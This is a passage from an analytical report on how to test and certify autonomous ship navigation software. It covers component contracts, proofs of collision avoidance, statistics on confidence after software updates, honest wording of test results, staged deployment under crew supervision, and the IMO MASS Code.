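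To organise the insight, Glomsrud and colleagues write a contract for each component. A contract states what the component guarantees and what it assumes about everything around it. The ferry follows a fixed path and avoids other vessels by changing speed. The contracts around its planner, the software that chooses the next speed and position, look like this in simplified form:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
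|---|---|---|
| Planner | A valid route and safety distance, data within an agreed accuracy, and orders carried out within an agreed accuracy | The next order keeps the ferry in a safe state |
| Sensing | Certain properties and behaviour of the obstacles at that location | Data on obstacles and on the ferry within the agreed accuracy |
| Positioning system | An order from the planner | The ferry reaches the ordered state within the agreed accuracy |
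| Person or system responsible for the ferry | – | A valid route and safety distance |

Contracts reveal faults that tests of single components miss. Suppose the planner keeps a safe distance as long as position errors stay below 8 metres, but the sensors only guarantee errors below 15 metres. Both components pass their own tests, but the ferry is still unsafe. The framework therefore checks separately that no component needs more than another provides. Contracts also define what the tests must cover. Simulations that give the planner exact positions do not cover the range of errors in the contract.

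Glomsrud and colleagues use the framework to list the evidence that the ferry needs, but they do not report test results for the planner. They also leave open how to derive the test scope, pass marks and simulator requirements from a contract.

An assurance case does not produce a value for θ by itself either. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for such cases for the British defence laboratory Dstl, recommend listing "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might not hold, such as a hazard that nobody considered, a biased author, or tests with too little coverage. Whoever writes the case then has to answer each one. How to turn the answers into a number is, in their words, "very much a research topic". Two careful assessors could therefore read the same case and settle on 80% and 90%, a difference of 9,000 encounters in the first table of θ values.

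### Proof that a planner obeys a rule

The strongest insight into a design is a proof that it always meets a requirement. Krasowski and Althoff aim to make a ship's planner, trained by reinforcement learning, provably comply with traffic rules. How much such proofs add to what is known about θ depends on their assumptions, which are easier to see in a deliberately simple case.

An invented ferry moves at up to 3 metres per second. It sets off only when no vessel is within 350 metres, and it stops whenever its sensors put a vessel closer than that. Assume that:

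1. No other vessel exceeds 8 metres per second, about 16 knots.
2. The sensors detect every vessel and are wrong by at most 20 metres.
3. The software gives the order to stop within 2 seconds.
4. The ferry then stops within 20 seconds and 30 metres.
5. The program on board does what the design specifies.

In the 22 seconds before the ferry stops, another vessel can come at most 176 metres closer, and the ferry itself moves at most 6 + 30 = 36 metres. Allowing 20 metres for the sensors, the other vessel is still at least 350 − 176 − 36 − 20 = 118 metres away when the ferry stops. This holds for any course, sudden turn or number of vessels, and no list of test scenarios could cover all of these cases.

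The result is also narrow, because proving that the ferry obeys one rule does not prove that it obeys the others. Another vessel can still run into the ferry when it is stationary. If the ferry is the stand-on vessel, stopping may breach Rule 17. A ferry that keeps stopping might also never get across a busy harbour.

The proof's assumptions can also fail. A boat at 15 metres per second covers 330 metres in those 22 seconds and could reach the ferry before the ferry has stopped. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a boat this fast, the proof does not apply to those encounters, and the ferry has to avoid 99% of the collisions in them by other means to keep its overall collision rate down to one in 100,000 encounters. An assessor can measure how often fast boats appear much more easily than how often the ferry collides. Doubts about the assumptions also limit θ. If each of the five independently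 has a 98% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 90%.

Glomsrud and colleagues combine formal methods with simulation because formal methods scale badly to a complete navigation system. Some of them had earlier proposed using a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs, to confirm that contracts fit together. Zhao and colleagues recommend a similar approach for cars, in which a simple safety monitor backs up the learned software and can bring the vehicle to a safe stop. Engineers can verify the monitor by conventional methods. But Bishop and colleagues caution that nobody can estimate how well a monitor works without considering the vehicle it protects, because a monitor that catches nearly all of one planner's mistakes may miss the different mistakes another planner makes.

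### What a software update does to the evidence

Strictly, failure-free encounters are evidence only about the version tested. But developers usually have reasons to think an update did not make the vessel less safe, and Zhao and colleagues show how to use that belief.

Their second theorem gives credit for the old version's record. The assessor adds a confidence φ that the new version is no worse than the old one. (This φ is unrelated to the doubt about dependent tests.) If the old version had m clean encounters and the new one has n, and the old version could have been practically perfect, the confidence in the new version is

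A / (A + B + C)

where A = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)ᵐ⁺ⁿ, B = (1 − θ)(1 − p)ᵐ⁺ⁿ and C = (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ. The formula requires φ + θ to exceed 1. Suppose the old prototype had just reached 95% confidence with its 8,300 clean encounters:

| Confidence φ that the update did no harm | New clean encounters needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 2,400 |
| 95% | 9,100 |
| 80% | 21,900 |

With φ at 95%, the update already requires more encounters than the 8,300 that the old version needed from the start. This is because the old version had design evidence to support a θ of 90%, while the formula uses only the probability that the new version is no worse. An assessor who can show that the design evidence still holds after the update may do better to start again with θ = 90%.

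Failure-free encounters with the old version also stop helping after a while. If that record is extremely long, the old version was probably almost perfect, and the least favourable explanation consistent with the record is that the update made the vessel less safe.

Developers usually repeat the old tests after an update, and how much evidence this restores depends on the tests. Passing DNV's 55 fixed situations shows that the update has not broken those 55, which supports a higher φ but adds nothing to n. Repeating a stored set of 8,300 random encounters provides more evidence. If nobody used the set to write, repair or tune the new version, a bad version would be as likely to fail on it as on a fresh sample, so a run without failures restores the evidence that the old version had. At one second per encounter, the repeat takes a little over two hours. The two runs do not count as 16,600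 encounters, however, because the versions probably share most of their faults, and encounters that did not reveal a shared fault the first time will not reveal it the second time.

Moving the same vessel to other waters raises a similar problem. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that moves from winter to summer traffic. In their example, the assessor is 80% confident in a low failure rate in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under these assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 failure-free summer ones. They leave changes to the software itself for later work.

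Sea trials are expensive to repeat, but a software update does not invalidate all the evidence from them. Measurements of radar errors and of how the hull turns concern the ship and the simulator, so they stay valid as long as the new software keeps to manoeuvres like those in the trials. Contracts help identify which of the other evidence remains valid. If only the planner changes and its contract stays the same, the evidence for the sensors and the positioning system still holds, and the developer has to retest the planner and then the whole ferry. If the new planner needs more accurate data, the developer also has to check the sensors against the stricter requirement.

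## Wording the claim and deciding what the vessel may do next

Most people who hear about a test result never see the logs behind it. A port official, an insurer or a buyer may read only a paragraph, so that paragraph has to include the conditions on which the result depends. With invented details, an honest account of the prototype's 55 runs could read:

> In November 2026 the developer ran version 2.4 of the prototype's navigation software through DNV's 55 standard encounters, once each, in version 7 of its own simulator. DNV's researchers chose the encounters by judgement, so the encounters are not a sample of real traffic. All target ships held their course and speed, even in the 36 encounters where at least one was crossing from port or overtaking and should have given way. The developer fixed the pass mark before the first run. No target ship could come within 0.5 nautical miles of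 the prototype. Where the COLREG required the prototype to manoeuvre, it had to turn at least 30 degrees with at least seven minutes left. Where it was the stand-on vessel, it had to hold its course and speed until seven minutes were left. For encounters in which these duties conflict, three master mariners agreed beforehand on the acceptable manoeuvres. All 55 runs passed. The closest distance was 0.52 miles in the tightest run, 0.81 miles in the median run and below 0.6 miles in six runs. Version 2.3 had failed four of the same encounters, and the developer changed the software before this series. The tests did not include fog, wind, waves, current, sensor errors, fishing or sailing vessels, or target ships that changed course. The developer has not compared the simulator with the vessel at sea. The results do not show how often the vessel would collide in service.

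A port authority that prefers a limit of 0.6 miles can see that six runs would fail it. The tightest run had 37 metres to spare. In the crossing from the earlier sections, a ten-second delay would use up almost all of that margin. The sentence about version 2.3 also matters, because the developer used these same encounters to repair the software.

### Three faulty versions

The phrase "validated in simulation" rests on the unstated assumption that the simulator behaves like the sea. IMO reserves "validated" for proof of safety in real-world operations. An annex to its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* also states that simulation "should not replace full-scale testing". The prototype has never been to sea, so its developer can write "tested in simulation" but not "validated".

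The phrase "COLREG-compliant" leaves out the pass mark of half a mile and seven minutes, which are the developer's own figures. It also suggests that the tests covered all the rules. Rule 5, for example, requires a look-out by hearing as well as by sight, but a vessel that cannot hear a fog signal could pass all 55 encounters. According to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026), most autonomous navigation systems cannot yet evaluate sound signals or radio calls, and IMO has set no specific standard for either.

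The claim "safe in all encounter types" assumes that one example can represent a whole type. DNV's set contains every combination of its types, but prototype B, with its narrow band of speeds, could pass every test and still collide in service.

The four claims from the first section need very different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does the developer have it? |
|---|---|---|
| The prototype behaved acceptably in these 55 runs | Logs, software and simulator versions, and a pass mark set before the runs | Yes |
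| It handles encounters of these kinds | Many random variants of each kind, a failure search with a known detection rate, and sea trials that show how far simulated distances are wrong | No |
| In stated operating conditions, its collision rate is below a stated number | The operational profile, about 30,000 clean random encounters for a limit of one in 10,000 (fewer with good design evidence), and a simulator checked against the sea | No |
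| It is safe | A collision rate as above, a comparison with crewed ships, evidence on groundings, fires and lost radio links, and an authority's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable | No |

### What a weak claim can justify

The developer has evidence for only the weakest claim, but the prototype does not have to stay in the simulator until the others are proved. Whoever approves the next step has to judge its total risk, and human supervision or operating restrictions can remove much of the risk that the software leaves.

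Suppose the developer has since run 3,000 encounters drawn at random from the traffic of one harbour, all without a collision. If the simulator is accurate, the 95% upper confidence bound is one collision in 1,000 encounters, nearly eight times the default benchmark of 1.3 in 10,000 for crossings. Suppose also that a crew can take over. To test how well they do so, the developer plants software errors in a bridge simulator, and the crew corrects all 59 of them in time. At 95% confidence, such a crew misses at most 5% of these errors. Multiplying the two bounds gives one collision in 20,000 encounters, which is below the benchmark. The confidence in this combined bound is at least 90%, not 95%, because either bound could be wrong.

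The multiplication is valid only if the drills resemble service. Officers who know they are in a drill watch more closely than officers who have seen the software steer correctly for three months. Fog can also keep the cameras and the officer from seeing at the same moment. The developer should therefore repeat the drills, unannounced, during the pilot.

A remote operator has less time. In the crossing used earlier, a 60-degree turn five minutes before the collision gives a passing distance of 0.59 miles. If the alarm sounds only then and the operator needs 90 seconds to understand the situation, the distance falls to 0.41 miles. To keep half a mile, the alarm has to sound at least five and three-quarter minutes before the collision. Prototype B would give no alarm, because its software doesn't detect that it has lost track of a ship. The operator therefore also needs a radar picture that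 does not pass through that software.

Lower speed gives everyone more time to react. In *Navigating the Uncharted Waters*, Arnaoot (2025) describes two vessels approaching head-on at 10 metres per second each, with a laser sensor that detects objects at 100 metres. They have five seconds to avoid a collision. At a quarter of the speed they would have 20, and a collision would do far less damage. Restricting where the vessel may operate removes encounters that the developer has not tested. For instance, the gap in the model statement matters less on a route without fishing grounds.

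### From the simulator to a reduced crew

Arnaoot proposes a gradual path to certification that starts with small vessels in controlled environments and ends in international waters. Kei (2026), in *MASS Momentum*, who is a vice president of the American class society ABS, also wants the industry to introduce autonomy in steps, beginning with software that only advises the crew. For the prototype, the steps could look like this:

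| Stage | What protects other ships | What to record | What sends the vessel back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | No real ship takes part | Every run, including failed ones, with versions and closest distances | A failure that nobody can explain keeps it here |
| Sea trial | Open water, hired target ships whose crews know the plan, and a crew ready to take over | Passing distances at sea and in the simulator, sensor errors, delays | Real distances fall short of simulated ones by more than the pass mark allows for |
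| Crewed pilot operation | A full bridge crew, a fixed route, a speed limit | Every encounter and every takeover by the crew | A near miss, or a takeover without which the vessel would have collided |
| Reduced crew | A remote operator and a tested fallback, such as stopping | The same, plus alarm times, response times and lost links | Late responses, more lost links than planned, or traffic outside the stated conditions |

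At every stage, a software change that affects manoeuvres sends the vessel back until the developer has repeated the relevant tests.

The 55 passes, reported as in the model statement, are a reasonable basis for the sea trial once the developer has simulated wind and sensor errors. They do not justify the pilot, where the vessel would meet strangers, who are much harder to protect than hired target ships in a planned trial.

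During the pilot, the crew's takeovers are the most valuable data. Suppose a ferry makes 40 crossings a day and meets a ship on a collision course once in 50 crossings, the rate Friis-Hansen calculated for the busy crossing. It has about 290 such encounters a year, or 400 in 16 months. If none ends in a collision, the upper bound on the collision rate per encounter is 0.75%, but the software and the crew produced that record together. Suppose the crew took over three times, and the developer reruns each case in the simulator without the takeover and finds that all three end in a collision. The software then has three failures in 400 encounters, and its upper bound is 1.9%. A developer who removed the crew because of the collision-free record would be relying on a figure that depended on the crew's takeovers.

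A pilot of this length has an 87% chance of including an encounter that triggers prototype B's fault. Rarer problems can stay hidden for much longer. A kind of encounter that makes up one in 1,000 would occur about once in three and a half years, so a one-year pilot would have a 75% chance of missing it. A 95% chance of meeting it at least once would take one ferry about ten years, or ten ferries about one year. Even then, a single encounter would be weak evidence, because the software might handle it and fail the next one. The developer should therefore simulate the rare kinds of encounter, and operators should pool their records.

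### What the IMO code asks for

IMO's code sets out a five-step approval process: preliminary design, preliminary approval, testing, final approval and operation. Before preliminary approval, the applicant submits a verification and validation plan to the "Administration", which in IMO's conventions means the government of the ship's flag state. The plan must consider the riskiest functions, wrong and unexpected inputs, the ship's reaction to faults, and its fallback states, which are predefined states for when it can no longer stay within its operational envelope. A list of 55 encounters with perfect data and no faults would cover little of this.

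The applicant submits each test procedure before the test and a report afterwards that links the results to the plan. IMO recommends model tests or simulations before the first full-scale test. A ship may then receive a provisional certificate and start operating while the tests continue, if its systems have passed their individual tests and the flag state has accepted any simulation results. The certificate is limited to a stated period and area, and the ship should have extra protection during that time, such as a mode of operation different from the final one. A human master remains responsible in every mode and must be on board if anyone else is.

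This resembles the staged path above, and the logging rules help with it. Under those rules, systems should keep enough data to reconstruct the ship's operations, including automated decisions, for at least 30 days. That is long enough to investigate an accident but far too short to learn about rare encounters, so a pilot operator should keep the logs for years.

Neither the approval chapter nor the navigation chapter contains a collision rate, a passing distance or a number of test encounters. The applicant and the flag state agree on the evaluation criteria for each ship, so two flag states could accept very different evidence for the same ship. *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice*, an October 2026 article from IMarEST, the institute of marine engineers, approves of this flexibility but asks which evidence shows that a fallback stays safe, and how such claims connect to testing and simulation.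 It also warns that the industry could fragment if every company, class society and regulator answers these questions separately.

Class societies could set a common standard for how much simulation evidence is enough, since a flag state may let the societies it recognises issue the certificates. IACS (2026), their international association, contributed definitions and technical advice to the code. But Kei observes that there is still no common benchmark for evaluating autonomous navigation, and suggests that standard frameworks for virtual testing could help in future. For now, developers have to negotiate how much simulation evidence they need.

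The code's voluntary period is also meant to produce evidence. In May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee agreed on an Experience-Building Phase, but IMO reports that the working group ran out of time to discuss a framework. The committee's next session runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), so there is no outcome as of early December. The group's draft tasks include a reporting template and the specifications for a shared data repository. If the template has ships report accidents but not encounters and takeovers, nobody will be able to calculate a rate from the repository.

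IMO plans to develop the binding code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested bringing the code into force in 2036 instead. The working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept that date for now.

Many prototypes fall outside the code because it applies to cargo ships under the SOLAS convention, the main treaty on ship safety. IMO invites governments to apply it to ships below 500 gross tonnage as far as practicable. IMO has separate interim guidelines for trials, and the European Commission has drawn up its own.

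### Service before proof

Some people in the industry object that a regulator who demanded a proven collision rate before any service would stop autonomous shipping altogether. The numbers support this objection, since no developer can stage the roughly 31,000 paired sea trials needed to check the simulator statistically. Some evidence, such as how other crews react to the vessel, comes only from real traffic. One view in the committee's debate was that the code should not create unintended barriers while technology and experience are still developing. Arnaoot expects autonomous ships to reduce accidents significantly, because human error contributes to most of them. If that is right, delay also leads to deaths, but nobody can yet say how many, because that depends on the collision rate still in dispute.

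Crewed shipping doesn't meet such a demand either. A newly qualified officer takes a watch before anyone has measured that officer's collision rate. Authorities rely on the officer's training, examinations and supervised sea time, and on the record of thousands of earlier officers who qualified the same way. Autonomous vessels have no such record, so the comparison supports a supervised start more than an unsupervised one.

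The opposing objection is that early service tests the vessel on people who never agreed to it. The crew of a fishing boat cannot opt out of an encounter with the prototype, may not know that software is steering it, and gain nothing if the trial succeeds. Governments can only partly consent on their behalf. According to the NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, the draft resolution urged coastal states to let autonomous ships enter, while the adopted text urges governments to facilitate their operation if satisfied that the ships comply with the code and any extra measures needed in their own waters. During the debate, one state reserved its right to regulate entry. The same contribution raised the possibility of strict liability for highly autonomous ships, under which the owner would pay for damage without proof of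 fault.

Mariners have never consented individually to the risks of conventional ships, so lack of consent can't rule out every trial. It does weigh heavily against any additional risk that benefits only the developer. How much risk a trial adds depends mostly on whether the supervising crew catches the software's mistakes, which a developer can measure by planting errors before the vessel meets other ships. If the crew catches them, a crewed trial exposes other ships to roughly the risk of an ordinary passage, and refusing it because the software's failure rate is unproven would give up evidence that nobody can get any other way. If the crew misses one error in three, lack of consent is a good reason to stop the trial.

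Removing the crew requires much stronger evidence, because fewer people can then correct the software's mistakes before they affect other ships. The developer should first have evidence for a stated collision rate on that route that accounts for the remote operator's measured performance. The port should tell local mariners about the vessel and publish its operator takeovers and near misses, and the owner should accept liability without proof of fault. Fishing crews still could not veto the vessel's operation, but they would know it was autonomous and could claim compensation without working out why the software failed.
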